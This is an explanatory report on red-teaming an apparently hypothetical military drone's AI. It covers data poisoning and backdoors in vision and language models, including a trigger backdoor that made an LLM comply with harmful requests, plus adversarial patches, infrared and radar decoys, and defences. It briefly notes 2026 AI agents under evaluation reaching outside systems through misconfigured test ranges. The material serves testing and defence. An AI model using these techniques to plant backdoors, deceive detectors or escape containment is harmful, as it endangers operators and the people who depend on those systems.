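Developers who test their own model have an incentive to pass it, and may overlook a flaw for the same reason they introduced it. The 2026 manual requires test teams to be independent of system development and, where the rules call for it, to hold formal cyber qualifications. Its glossary allows a test team to include people from the government, a developer or a third party, so a contractor could apparently meet the independence requirement for some tests by using a separate group of its own employees.

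Under the 2024 manual, the programme manager and the test organisations also appoint a trusted agent, who helps keep the independent test data from the developers. A red team could protect its attacks in the same way. If the contractor saw the exact attack patterns in advance, it could train the vision model to recognise those and leave the model vulnerable to others.

Finding qualified people may be harder than keeping them independent. An attack on the drone requires someone who can work out how a model's parameters shape its errors and someone who knows how an intruder gets into a military network. The 2024 manual requires the test planning group to include AI experts. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* reports that the department needs more operational testers, cyber assessment teams and red teams, and that cyber test teams need more expertise in AI and machine-learning approaches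 to cyber attack and defence. Such expertise also includes using AI to attack networks, so this is only indirect evidence of a shortage of people who can attack AI models. The document gives no headcount for either skill.

The shortage predates the 2025 staff cuts. In January 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that the office's annual report had found testers short of facilities, tools and expertise for AI and other new technologies. The cuts then limited the depth and breadth of oversight, according to a report by the GAO, Congress's audit agency, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

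Military Times reports that the cuts eliminated the office's directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, while the office set up new cyber and space units and staffed them faster than most of its other units. The office may therefore be protecting its cyber skills while losing some of the people who understand AI, although some of them could have moved to the new units.

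The 2026 manual could ease the shortage of certified Pentagon red teams, because it doesn't require them for developmental tests on a closed range (one with no connection to outside networks). A programme could bring in machine-learning researchers to attack the vision model there and save the certified teams for the connected system.

### Ranges, digital twins and isolation

Testers can attack a copy of the system in a laboratory, the real system on a range, or a mixture of the two. A digital twin is a virtual counterpart of a particular system, which testers can attack repeatedly and then restore. In a hardware-in-the-loop laboratory, they connect real equipment to a simulator. For example, a drone's actual computer might process images of a simulated road. A cyber range is a controlled network where testers can use attacks that would be too dangerous on a live network.

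The 2026 manual favours ranges, simulations and laboratories early in development, and direct access to realistically configured vehicles and aircraft when possible. If an attack could endanger people or a real mission, testers must use a cyber range instead of the live system. The GAO has recommended that the Pentagon involve testers in acquisition strategies and require iterative testing with digital twins. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the GAO report's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five, and rejected one.

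A digital twin suits the drone's language model much better than its vision model. If the government holds the language model's weights, testers can run an exact copy on the same software with recorded messages. The vision model's output depends on light, dust, camera vibration and the texture of cloth, and a simulator may get any of these wrong. Testers could find a pattern that works only on simulated trucks, or miss one that works on real ones. They should search for attacks in the simulator and confirm the best ones outdoors, using the compressed model that will run on the drone.

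The facilities for such testing are incomplete. DOT&E calls for investment in a credible synthetic range for autonomous systems that can test both hardware and software under realistic conditions. It also asks for better networks to stand in for real targets and better emulation of opposing forces in tests of cyber capabilities. Without such facilities, a programme may be unable to run tests that are both realistic and safe.

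Isolation makes choosing a test environment harder for language models. The safest test range has no outside connection, but testers need one to reach a model on a vendor's server. The vendor could install a copy inside the range, or the testers could open a single monitored link to the model and block all other connections. A copy is safer, though it may lack the filters that protect the commercial service.

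Existing procedures mostly address risks from the red team's own tools. Before an event, testers verify that these tools won't cause unintended harm, and a readiness review confirms that the test equipment adds no unplanned risk. An AI agent, a model that can take actions such as running programs or sending messages, could also cause harm during a test. In 2026, AI agents under evaluation reached real outside systems because people had misconfigured the test environments. The team should therefore try to break out of the test range before putting an agent in it, and give the agent only dummy passwords. During the test, someone outside the range should watch the agent's traffic and have the authority to cut the connection.

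## Data poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning happens before the red team sees the drone, so testers have to look for traces of it in the data and the model, or retrain a copy of the model on data they have poisoned themselves and see whether anyone notices.

### How altered examples change a model

A training program adjusts the vision model's parameters to minimise the sum of *L(f(x), y)* over all labelled images, where *L* is the penalty when the model's answer *f(x)* differs from the label *y*. The program treats every label as correct, so a false label shifts the parameters as readily as a correct one.

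The effect of false labels depends on whether they contradict the correct ones. If an attacker relabels thousands of ordinary truck pictures as empty road, the model gets similar trucks with opposite labels, cannot fit both, and misses trucks of every kind. This lowers general performance, and a test set with correct labels will expose it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an earlier attack in which poisoning 10 percent of the data made a model misclassify a chosen class 99 percent of the time. Gu and colleagues expected a validation set to reveal the damage before anyone used the model.

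A backdoor avoids the contradiction. The attacker copies a few hundred truck pictures, paints a white stripe on each truck, and labels the copies as empty road. No correctly labelled picture contains a striped truck, so the model can fit both groups by recognising trucks as before and reporting empty road whenever the stripe appears. The model learns this exception during training because it lowers the total error, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the training program or the parameters.

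Gu and colleagues put a backdoor in a model that read American street signs. The model read stop signs as speed limit signs when they carried a small sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, but its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1 percent. Some of the backdoor survived retraining on Swedish signs, and the retrained model did 25 percent worse on average when a sticker was present.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without changing any labels. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes models that sort PDF files into harmless and malicious. The testers added a pattern to some of the harmless training files and left the labels alone. The models learned to associate the pattern with harmless files, so an attacker could get malware classified as harmless by adding the pattern to it. In the drone example, an attacker would add a white stripe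 to haystacks and sheds that are correctly labelled as not being vehicles, so checking the labels would not reveal the backdoor.

### Two measures, and why the usual one misses a backdoor

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. For a backdoor, attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that produce the attacker's intended output, counting only inputs for which that output is wrong. Testers need both measures because a model that labels every scene "empty road" would have a perfect attack success rate for the white stripe without having a backdoor, and its fault would be obvious on ordinary inputs.

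The two measures use different inputs, so a high clean accuracy places almost no limit on the attack success rate. An ordinary test set would usually miss even a trigger ten times as common as the one-in-a-million pattern in the earlier example. If the trigger occurs naturally in 1 of 100,000 images and the test set has 10,000, the probability that the set contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5 percent.

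When the trigger does come up, the model gets perhaps one more image wrong, and its score drops by a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too little for anyone to investigate. A larger test set helps only if the trigger occurs naturally, and a careful attacker will choose one that doesn't.

Testers struggle to measure a backdoor's attack success rate directly because only the attacker knows the trigger. Someone who knew it could easily paste it on a thousand images and count how often the attack worked.

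### How much poison an attacker needs

For years, researchers assumed that an attacker could alter the training data and rarely asked how. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways, one of which uses expired domain names. Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the collection later. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of either LAION-400M or the larger COYO-700M. In LAION-400M, that is roughly 40,000 of about 400 million images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02 and 0.79 percent of each of the ten collections examined.

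Their other attack targets collections that copy a site such as Wikipedia on a fixed schedule. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but an attacker who knows when the copying program will reach a page can change it just beforehand. The false text then stays in the copy after the editors have fixed the page. The researchers showed that such attacks were possible, but knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time.

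In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of a large language model's training data, such as 0.1 percent, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until it encountered the trigger phrase and then produce gibberish.

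One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to plant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016 percent of its training data. The team also used fine-tuning, a short round of further training, to plant a more dangerous backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests when they contained the trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

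The backdoored models also mostly behaved normally when given phrases that resembled the trigger, so a tester who guesses a trigger almost correctly may still miss the backdoor.

The study has limits. Gibberish is easy to teach and fairly harmless, and nobody knows whether 250 documents could teach a model to leave armoured columns out of its summaries. The largest model was small by the standards of 2026. Further clean training slowly weakened one of the backdoors, and the researchers did not put the pretrained models through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Reese and colleagues summarise a 2024 study in which poison amounting to 0.1 percent of the training data survived that later training for three of four attack goals. For gibberish, 0.001 percent was enough.

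A programme can't make a poisoned dataset safe by adding more clean data, and a gate that accepts datasets with less than some small percentage of suspicious examples offers little protection.

### Auditing where the data came from

Testers can start by checking who collected each part of the data, who labelled it, and who could have changed it since. The Department of Defense manual on AI testing supports this by requiring the test strategy to include data cards, short documents that record a dataset's sources, collection and labelling. Test plans must also account for poisoning, whether malicious or accidental.

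A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If the people who assembled a dataset publish a hash for each picture, a later user can detect a substitution. Six of the ten collections that Carlini and colleagues examined adopted their recommended checks. But harmless changes, such as resizing a picture, also change the hash. A matching hash shows only that a picture is the one the collector saw, so a picture will still pass the check if a bribed labeller drew the stripe on it before anyone computed the hash.

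Auditors can reliably find poisoned data by reading samples only when the dataset is small. If an attacker has placed 250 poisoned documents in a collection of 100 million, auditors who read 10,000 at random have about a 2.5 percent chance of drawing any of them. If the 250 are in a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples, auditors who read only 2,000 at random will almost certainly draw several, though they still have to recognise them. A programme should therefore spend its auditors' time on the data that it or its contractor collected, and treat anything from the open web as possibly poisoned.

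### Searching the model

Testers who have the model itself can try to reconstruct the trigger through trigger inversion. For each answer the model can give, a program searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model wrongly give that answer on nearly all of a set of clean images. Most answers require a large, obvious pattern. If a tiny patch makes the model label nearly every image as empty road, the model may have a backdoor, and the testers have an approximate picture of the trigger to show the developers.

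Weight analysis, the main alternative, checks the parameters for statistical anomalies without running the model. It is faster but usually needs comparable clean models, and it works less well on large models.

The best evidence on both methods comes from TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Its test teams trained many models and planted backdoors in some. In one set of 288 street-sign models, 144 had a backdoor. Research teams then submitted detection software, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran on models the researchers had never seen.

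The programme scored detectors by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUC equals the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the trigger inversion results that Reese and colleagues list for three research teams.

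| What the models did | Rounds | Best AUC in each round | Lowest AUC listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify images | 5 | 0.86–0.93 | 0.61 |
| Find objects in images | 2 | 0.93–0.96 | 0.93 |
| Text tasks, such as answering questions | 5 | 0.92–0.95 | 0.75 |
| Play a simple game | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spot malicious Android apps | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Spot malicious network traffic | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
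| Generate text (large language models) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The drone's vision model finds objects in images, so 0.93 to 0.96 is the most relevant result. The score is good, but the conditions were favourable. Trigger inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger, and the final report claims acceptable results for it in more than half of the programme's rounds, but not all. Detectors also tended to overfit to patterns in a particular round and did worse on anything new.

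Real backdoors are rare, which also makes a detector's alarms less reliable. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones. If half of all models have backdoors, as in that street-sign set, 90 percent of its alarms are correct. If only 1 model in 100 has one, about 8 percent are correct. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer look, not automatic rejection.

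Some false alarms are still useful. The programme found that clean models can develop "natural trojans", shortcuts they learn from unpoisoned data, such as treating a grassy background as evidence of a cow. An enemy who finds such a shortcut could exploit it, so it matters little to a commander that nobody planted it.

The perfect score for language models in the table came from a limited test, and the same final report calls large language models a security crisis and ordinary detection methods obsolete for them. The test models had no more than about seven billion parameters. Their makers had fine-tuned them from existing models, which makes detection easier because a tester can study what changed. Every planted trigger also worked at least 95 percent of the time. When the testers tried the four best detectors on models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst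 did about as well as guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, by contrast, less reliable backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

An unreliable backdoor may still be enough for an enemy. If a painted stripe triggers the backdoor and hides a truck only 40 percent of the time, the enemy can paint it on every truck in its army and hide 40 percent of them on average.

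Testers can also train a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity, to tell triggered inputs from clean ones. In TrojAI's language models, probes averaged an AUC of 0.998 when the attacker's phrase came straight after the trigger and 0.865 when it came at a random later point. Because testers need triggered examples to train a probe, probes are more useful for confirming a suspected trigger than for finding an unknown one.

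A programme that finds a backdoor should not count on removing it. Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's ordinary performance. If the programme has the resources, retraining the model on trusted data is safer than repairing it.

### Planting known poison

When auditors find no poisoned data, the data may be clean or their methods may be bad. A seeded-poison exercise can distinguish between these explanations. Testers copy the whole pipeline, from the arrival of new images to the acceptance test, plant known poison in the copy, and check whether the normal controls catch it.

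For the drone, the exercise could run as follows:

1. The trusted agent, who already keeps the independent test data from the developers, makes several copies of the training set. He poisons some in different ways and leaves others clean.
2. He trains a model on each poisoned copy with the controls switched off and measures the attack success rate. If the backdoor did not take, a control that misses the poison has not really failed.
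3. Staff run their usual checks on all the copies without knowing which contain poison.
4. The agent records which control caught each attack, at what stage, and how often staff raised an alarm over clean data.
5. He destroys the poisoned data and models, so that none can reach a real aircraft.

The agent should include poison with correct labels and backdoors that work only some of the time, since these get past label checks and some detectors. He should also change the set for each test. Otherwise staff will learn to find last year's trigger, much as the TrojAI detectors learned the patterns specific to their test rounds.

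TrojAI is the closest large precedent, but it mostly tested software that examines finished models. A seeded exercise also tests the people and the checks in place before a model is finished, when a programme has its best chance of stopping an attack. The Department of Defense manual requires survivability testing to include data poisoning but gives no method for testing a finished system for it. A seeded exercise would be a sensible way to comply.

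Cost limits where this will work. A contractor can probably retrain a small vision model dozens of times. Nobody will train a large commercial language model from scratch for an exercise, but testers can plant poisoned examples in the much smaller set of military documents that the programme uses for fine-tuning. The result also measures only how well the controls work. Even if staff catch nine of ten planted attacks, the real training set may still contain an attack of the kind they missed.

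### Backdoors that no inspection can find

Some backdoors may be impossible to find in a finished model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two results of this kind in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, both about attackers who train the model themselves.

One backdoor method uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to a model. When an input carries a valid signature, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves normally. A tester who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor. The method works for any model, but only against such black-box testing. Someone with full access could notice the added signature check, and Reese and colleagues point out that comparing a delivered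 model's architecture with the published design is fairly easy.

The stronger result is a backdoor that white-box testing also cannot detect. In learning over random features, a program draws random numbers that determine what the model measures in each input, then trains the model on those measurements. The attacker replaces the random numbers with ones that look random but contain a secret pattern. Even a tester who has the architecture, the parameters and the training data cannot detect the substitution, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

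This proof is a serious warning about buying models from an untrusted trainer, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. The white-box result applies to specific training methods and has not been shown for the deep networks in a typical drone. The attacker must also control the training or its randomness, so the proof does not cover an enemy who can only add images to the dataset.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) draws that boundary more sharply. It argues that if the secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, an attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for a defender to learn. The training procedure must be able to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same procedure. Experiments on four language models with seven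 to nine billion parameters fitted the theory, and no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

To apply the theorem, a defender needs the model's parameters and a representative sample of inputs labelled by whether they trigger the backdoor, but rarely has such a sample before an attack. The theorem also concerns reconstructing a rule rather than detecting that one exists, and it does not cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has tuned to a secret key. It is therefore more useful for investigating an incident than for deciding whether a drone passes the security gate.

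If a model is small, the government can guard against a dishonest trainer more directly by retraining the model with the same data and published training method, but choosing the random numbers itself. This removes backdoors that depend on tampered randomness or added machinery, but not those that come from the data. The programme would need the contractor's training settings, which testers should already seek under the 2024 manual.

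### What a clean result covers

A clean result from the drone's gate would mean that auditors found no unexplained data, that the searches found no small trigger, and that the same controls caught a known share of planted poison. This is useful evidence, though no finite set of tests can prove that a backdoor is absent. With the detector that catches 90 percent of backdoors and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean models, a model that had a 1 in 100 chance of containing a backdoor has about a 1 in 900 chance after passing. That estimate holds only if the enemy's backdoor resembles those on which testers measured the detector, and a capable state will have read the same research and may design its backdoor to differ.

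The result also applies only to the exact model that the testers examined. If the contractor retrains it on new images, some of those images may be poisoned. An enemy can do this more easily to the drone than to most systems, because the drone collects its new images over his territory. If he knows that the images will be used for training, he can choose which vehicles to park beside the road and how to paint them.

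The Department of Defense manual covers some of this. Test plans must state how often a model will train, whether it will train during test events, and what must be retested afterwards. Test organisations must support a return to an earlier version. The programme manager must also set criteria for retesting after fielding, but the manual does not specify them. Any update to the parameters should probably trigger retesting for poisoning, since a few hundred poisoned examples may be enough to compromise a model. This need not be a full campaign each time. Staff can audit only the new data, rerun the automated trigger searches, and repeat the seeded exercise only when the pipeline or the people running it change.

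There is no time to run these tests on a model that keeps learning in flight. The programme would have to freeze the model between updates or accept flying an untested version.

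## Evasion: inputs and objects made to deceive a model

An enemy who never gets near the training data can still try evasion, by changing what reaches the drone's camera.

### The attack as a search

Researchers write evasion as a maximisation problem:

max *L(f(x + δ), y)*, over all changes *δ* in *S*.

Here *x* is the original image as a list of pixel values, *y* is the right answer ("truck") and *f* is the model. *L* is the penalty that training minimises, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. *δ* is the attacker's change to the image, and *S* is the set of changes the attacker can make, such as shifting every pixel by at most 1 percent or replacing the pixels in one small square. The attacker holds the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise the penalty.

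Suppose a toy model uses only two features of an image, each between 0 and 1. Feature *a* measures straight edges and feature *b* measures greenness. The model computes 3*a* − *b* − 1 and classifies the image as a truck if the score is above zero. An image with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5 scores 1.8 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.3, so the model classifies it as a truck.

If the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1, he lowers *a* to 0.5, because straight edges raise the score, and raises *b* to 0.6, because greenness lowers it. The score becomes 1.5 − 0.6 − 1 = −0.1, so the model no longer detects the truck. If *L* is the usual logistic penalty, ln(1 + e^(−score)) for a truck, it rises from 0.55 to 0.74.

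If he had moved both features by 0.1 in random directions, only one of the four possible combinations would have hidden the truck. Random noise is therefore a poor substitute for an attack test. His deliberate changes lowered the score by the size of the change times the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs: 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.4. A real image has far more than two features, so tiny changes add up. With 100,000 pixels that each have a weight of 0.001, shifting every pixel by 0.01 moves the score by one point.

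A deep network has no such fixed weights, but an attacker who has its parameters can calculate the gradient, which is how quickly the penalty rises as each pixel changes. The attacker's program nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the penalty, undoes any change outside *S*, recalculates the gradient and repeats. An attacker without the parameters can estimate the gradient from many queries or develop the attack on a copied model.

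### From pixels to paint

Only an intruder in the drone's computer could change individual pixels. An enemy on the ground changes the scene, so his *S* contains whatever he can print, paint, hang over a truck, heat or cool. A printed patch covers part of a vehicle and a paint scheme covers all of it. A decoy is meant to make the model report a truck where there is none.

He also doesn't know the height, angle or light in which the drone will photograph the truck. Attackers therefore optimise a pattern *p* over many simulated conditions at once, a method called expectation over transformation:

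max over *p* of the average of *L(f(t(x, p)), y)*, over random draws of *t*.

Each *t* places the pattern *p* in the scene at a different angle, distance and brightness, and may add printing and camera errors. The program keeps the changes to *p* that, on average across these variations, help deceive the model.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, added three physical limits to this search for patches on vehicle roofs. They printed and scanned 216 colours, found the prints 46 percent less colourful on average than the digital originals, and restricted one of their patches to colours their printer could produce. They required the patch to fit on one flat panel. They also removed detail too fine for the camera, which blends together the dots that fall within a single pixel. A patch with *R* dots along a side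 of *s* metres has *Rg*/*s* dots across the width of each pixel, where *g* is the width of ground in metres that a pixel covers. For 256 dots across 2 metres, at 5.6 centimetres per pixel, that is about seven dots.

Attackers can also build such limits into the penalty. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) penalised colours that printers reproduce badly and smoothed the pattern by penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring dots. In digital tests, strips around a car cut the detector's confidence by 33 percent with no smoothing, 81 percent with a little and 47 percent with a lot.

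A patch that has to work everywhere is much less effective than one made for a single image. Shrestha and colleagues optimised a separate printable patch for each of 24 simulated images, and every patch made the model miss the vehicle. A single patch designed for all vehicles and heights succeeded in only 42 percent of the same images. An enemy painting trucks before a battle can't tailor a pattern to each image, because the drone hasn't taken the images yet.

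### Results outside the computer

Woo and Lee report tests on three real cars, filmed from a building at a height of about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres. The detector was YOLOv3, an older model that they had adapted to overhead images. In digital tests, strips on the ground around a car worked best, cutting the detector's confidence by 86 percent, compared with 73 percent for a patch on the roof. Outdoors, roof patches worked better. In the street scenes, they left the detector with 20 to 34 percent of its normal confidence, compared with 43 and 75 percent for the strips. The strips have to line up with the car, while a roof patch moves with it.

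In the car park, roof patches reduced the model's confidence to between 21 and 75 percent of normal, so the same kind of attack could be very effective or fairly weak. Woo and Lee's table of field results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may be older than the paper. They are also averages of confidence, so a commander can't tell from them how often the model failed to detect a car.

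Shrestha and colleagues used die-cast model cars to test how often a printed patch made a detector miss a vehicle. They photographed 24 pairs of scenes with and without the patch, at distances scaled to match a drone's view. The patch never succeeded in the 21 pairs within the range of heights used in their simulation. With no successes in *n* independent trials, the 95 percent upper limit on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or 13.3 percent for 21 trials. The success rate in simulation was 12.1 percent, below that limit, so the experiment could not show whether the attack was weaker outside simulation. They estimate that about 100 pairs would be enough to tell.

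In their simulations, a patch could quickly become less effective with distance. Against one model, in views from almost directly overhead, success fell from 69 percent at 19–30 metres to 4 percent at 50–63 metres. Success also fell as the camera tilted away from vertical, reaching zero beyond 60 degrees. Flying higher might help a drone avoid being deceived by such a patch, but its images would contain less detail.

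Many "physical" results come from tests on toy cars rather than full-size vehicles in field conditions. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale cars. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) used a 1:18 scale car and reported high success rates, from 66 to 73 percent, across three model families. These rates were lower than in simulation, which the paper attributes mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes.

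Any object on a vehicle changes its appearance, so a test needs a control, such as a plain cover of the same size. A red team that reports only the raw drop in detection may be measuring an effect that a plain cover would also have. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, an optimised roof patch cut a standard detection score from 56 to 6, but a random pattern alone cut it to 20, about 70 percent of that drop. An ordinary cargo marking accounted for roughly a third to nine tenths of the attack's apparent success, going by the rates that Shrestha and colleagues list for four detectors. Once they subtracted the marking's effect, no detector lost more than 2.6 percentage points.

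### Infrared, radar and combined sensors

*CDUPatch* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way around the defence of adding an infrared camera. The team includes researchers from the Chinese Academy of Military Science. The defence is meant to work because a printed colour need not look unusual in infrared. But dark colours absorb more sunlight than pale ones, so a coloured board in the sun also forms a pattern of warm and cool areas. The team trained a small network to predict this infrared pattern from the colours, then optimised one patch against both cameras.

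On digital images from one drone dataset, the patch hid 58 to 70 percent of vehicles, depending on the detector, compared with 2 to 11 percent for random patches. Patches optimised for one detector still hid 45 to 57 percent when the team tested them on another. The team also put boards 1.2 metres square on car roofs outdoors and reported that the attack worked at roughly 10 to 100 metres. In a comparison labelled as real-world, they reported that the optimised patch succeeded in 71.5 percent of cases against visible detection and 75.6 percent against infrared, while single-colour patches succeeded in at most 11 percent. The visible figure is identical to one of the paper's digital results, so it may not come from separate field trials. The infrared effect depends on the sun, so it presumably fades at night.

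Tests of infrared attacks can also leave out the hardest cases for the attacker, such as targets that appear small in the image. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) tested patches on pedestrians but kept only people more than 120 pixels tall. In the simulated images used by Shrestha and colleagues, a whole vehicle seen from 60 metres up typically covered about 700 pixels, or roughly 26 by 26.

For radar, the evidence comes from simulation. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, studied synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from echoes collected along a flight path. Their program chose where to place metal corner reflectors on and around a tank without knowing the radar's viewing angle. Four reflectors placed this way fooled the recognition model in 69 percent of cases, compared with 7 percent for random placement. When the attacker knew the exact viewing angle, one reflector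 fooled the model in 99 percent of cases. The simulation left out radar shadows and any echoes bouncing between the tank and the reflectors, and the paper reports that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on this kind of radar.

### Defences that only look strong

Suppose the contractor adds a filter that finds sharply textured squares in an image and blurs them, and nearly all of the red team's old patterns then fail. That proves little, because the enemy can put the same filter in front of his own copy of the model and search for a smoother pattern that gets through. This is called an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that printable patches may already be harder for such filters to find, because they contain less fine texture, but the researchers did not test any defence.

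A defence can also pass a test because the attack program stopped working. Some defences leave the damaging inputs in place but make the gradient useless, so a search that follows it fails to find them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on this effect, and new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

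The same mistake can happen by accident. When Shrestha and colleagues first attacked a model called Swin-T, a fault in the attack's training made the model look immune by design. The attack succeeded in 0.5 percent of cases, hardly better than the 0.3 percent for a plain marking. After they repaired the training, the rate rose to 5.9 percent, which showed that the model was fairly resistant but not immune.

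Testers can catch many such failures with simple checks. A longer search for an adversarial input should do at least as well as a shorter one, and an attack that uses the model's parameters should do at least as well as one that doesn't. If the attacker may replace the entire image, the attack should almost always succeed. When one of these checks fails, the attack is probably broken, and the team should fix it before concluding that the defence works.

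### Robust accuracy, certificates and their price

Robust accuracy counts only the images that a model gets right under every change in *S*. No tester can try every change, so an attack test gives an upper limit on robust accuracy. If the best attack tried fails on 62 of 100 images, robust accuracy on those 100 images is at most 62 percent, because a better attack might succeed on some of the 62.

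A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change in *S* can alter the answer for a given image, so counting certified images gives a lower limit on robust accuracy. The toy model is simple enough to certify by hand. The image scored 0.3, and a change of size *ε* to both features lowers the score by at most 4*ε*, so no change smaller than 0.3/4 = 0.075 can hide the truck. If a program could certify 35 of the 100 images, robust accuracy on the full set would lie between 35 and 62 percent.

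To defend against patches, a designer can split the image into overlapping windows, have the model classify each one separately, and take a majority vote. The windows are arranged so that a patch can touch only a limited number of them. Suppose there are 25 windows and a patch can reach at most nine. If 22 windows correctly identify a truck, the result is guaranteed, because "truck" still wins by 13 to 12 even if the enemy flips nine of them. If only 20 do, flipping nine could change the result. Because each window shows only part of the scene, ordinary mistakes become more likely. The proof also covers only the assumed size and number of patches, so it doesn't hold if the enemy uses a larger tarpaulin.

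Adversarial training is the most direct practical defence. During training, a program searches for the most damaging change to each image, and the model then trains on the altered images. If each search takes ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. The model becomes robust mainly to the changes it trained on, so training against faint pixel noise may do little against a printed patch.

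Adversarial training can also lower ordinary accuracy. Suppose a model can identify a truck correctly 90 percent of the time from its shape alone, and 97 percent of the time from its shape and colour. An enemy can repaint a truck more easily than reshape it, so a robust model learns to rely on shape and loses the extra seven points when nobody attacks. Madry and colleagues (2018) measured such a loss in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. On a benchmark of small photographs, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy from 95 to 87 percent and raised accuracy under a strong attack from 4 to 46 percent. Later methods have improved both figures without removing the trade-off. The trade-off may well be worth making for a drone that will face a capable enemy, but the commander should know how much ordinary accuracy the drone loses.

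### GARD and what followed

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, launched the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme because existing defences protected models only against specific, predefined attacks (DARPA, 2019). The programme aimed to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against broad categories of attack, and more realistic ways of testing those defences.

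The programme's most lasting products are probably its testing tools. DARPA's *GARD* lists four:

- Armory, a virtual platform for repeatable tests of defences
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical patches in real scenes
- a set of "test dummies" from Google Research, simple defences on which people can practise

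The toolbox began outside the programme, and DARPA (2021) described GARD's work as maturing it into a standard. DARPA's summary gives no figure for how well any GARD defence worked. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the programme was due to wind down in fiscal 2024 and that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had received some of its tools. DOT&E also lists them on its website, so operational testers can find them. A repeatable set of known attacks is a good starting point for a gate, but the gate would also need adaptive attacks.

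According to DARPA's *SABER*, the summary of the later programme, the operational security risks of battlefield AI remained "largely unknown".

### A test sequence for the drone

The red team can test evasion in three stages, each of which brings in more of the real world.

The team starts with a digital search, using the parameters of the compressed vision model deployed on the drone and images from the drone's camera. For each image, it compares the truck bare, with a plain cover, and with an optimised cover. Because Woo and Lee's best digital placement did worse outdoors, the team should take several placements to the next stage, not just the best one.

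In the hardware-in-the-loop stage, the team puts images or scale models in front of the real camera, connected to the drone's real computer. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a cheap version of the camera setup, using projected scenes, printed vehicles 18 centimetres long and a phone camera. Before testing an attack, the team must check that the model can find the bare vehicle. Shrestha and colleagues learned afterwards that one of their models had adequately outlined the vehicle in only 5 of 24 clean photographs, so they could not test the attack on it.

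On the range, the drone flies over full-size trucks at the heights and angles it would use in war. The team varies the order of the bare, plain and patterned trucks so that changing light doesn't favour one of them. Successive frames of the same truck are not independent, so the team should count each pass, rather than each frame, as a trial. By the formula above, the team needs 59 independent passes without a successful attack to show, at 95 percent confidence, that the attack's success rate is below 5 percent, and 299 to show that it is below 1 percent.

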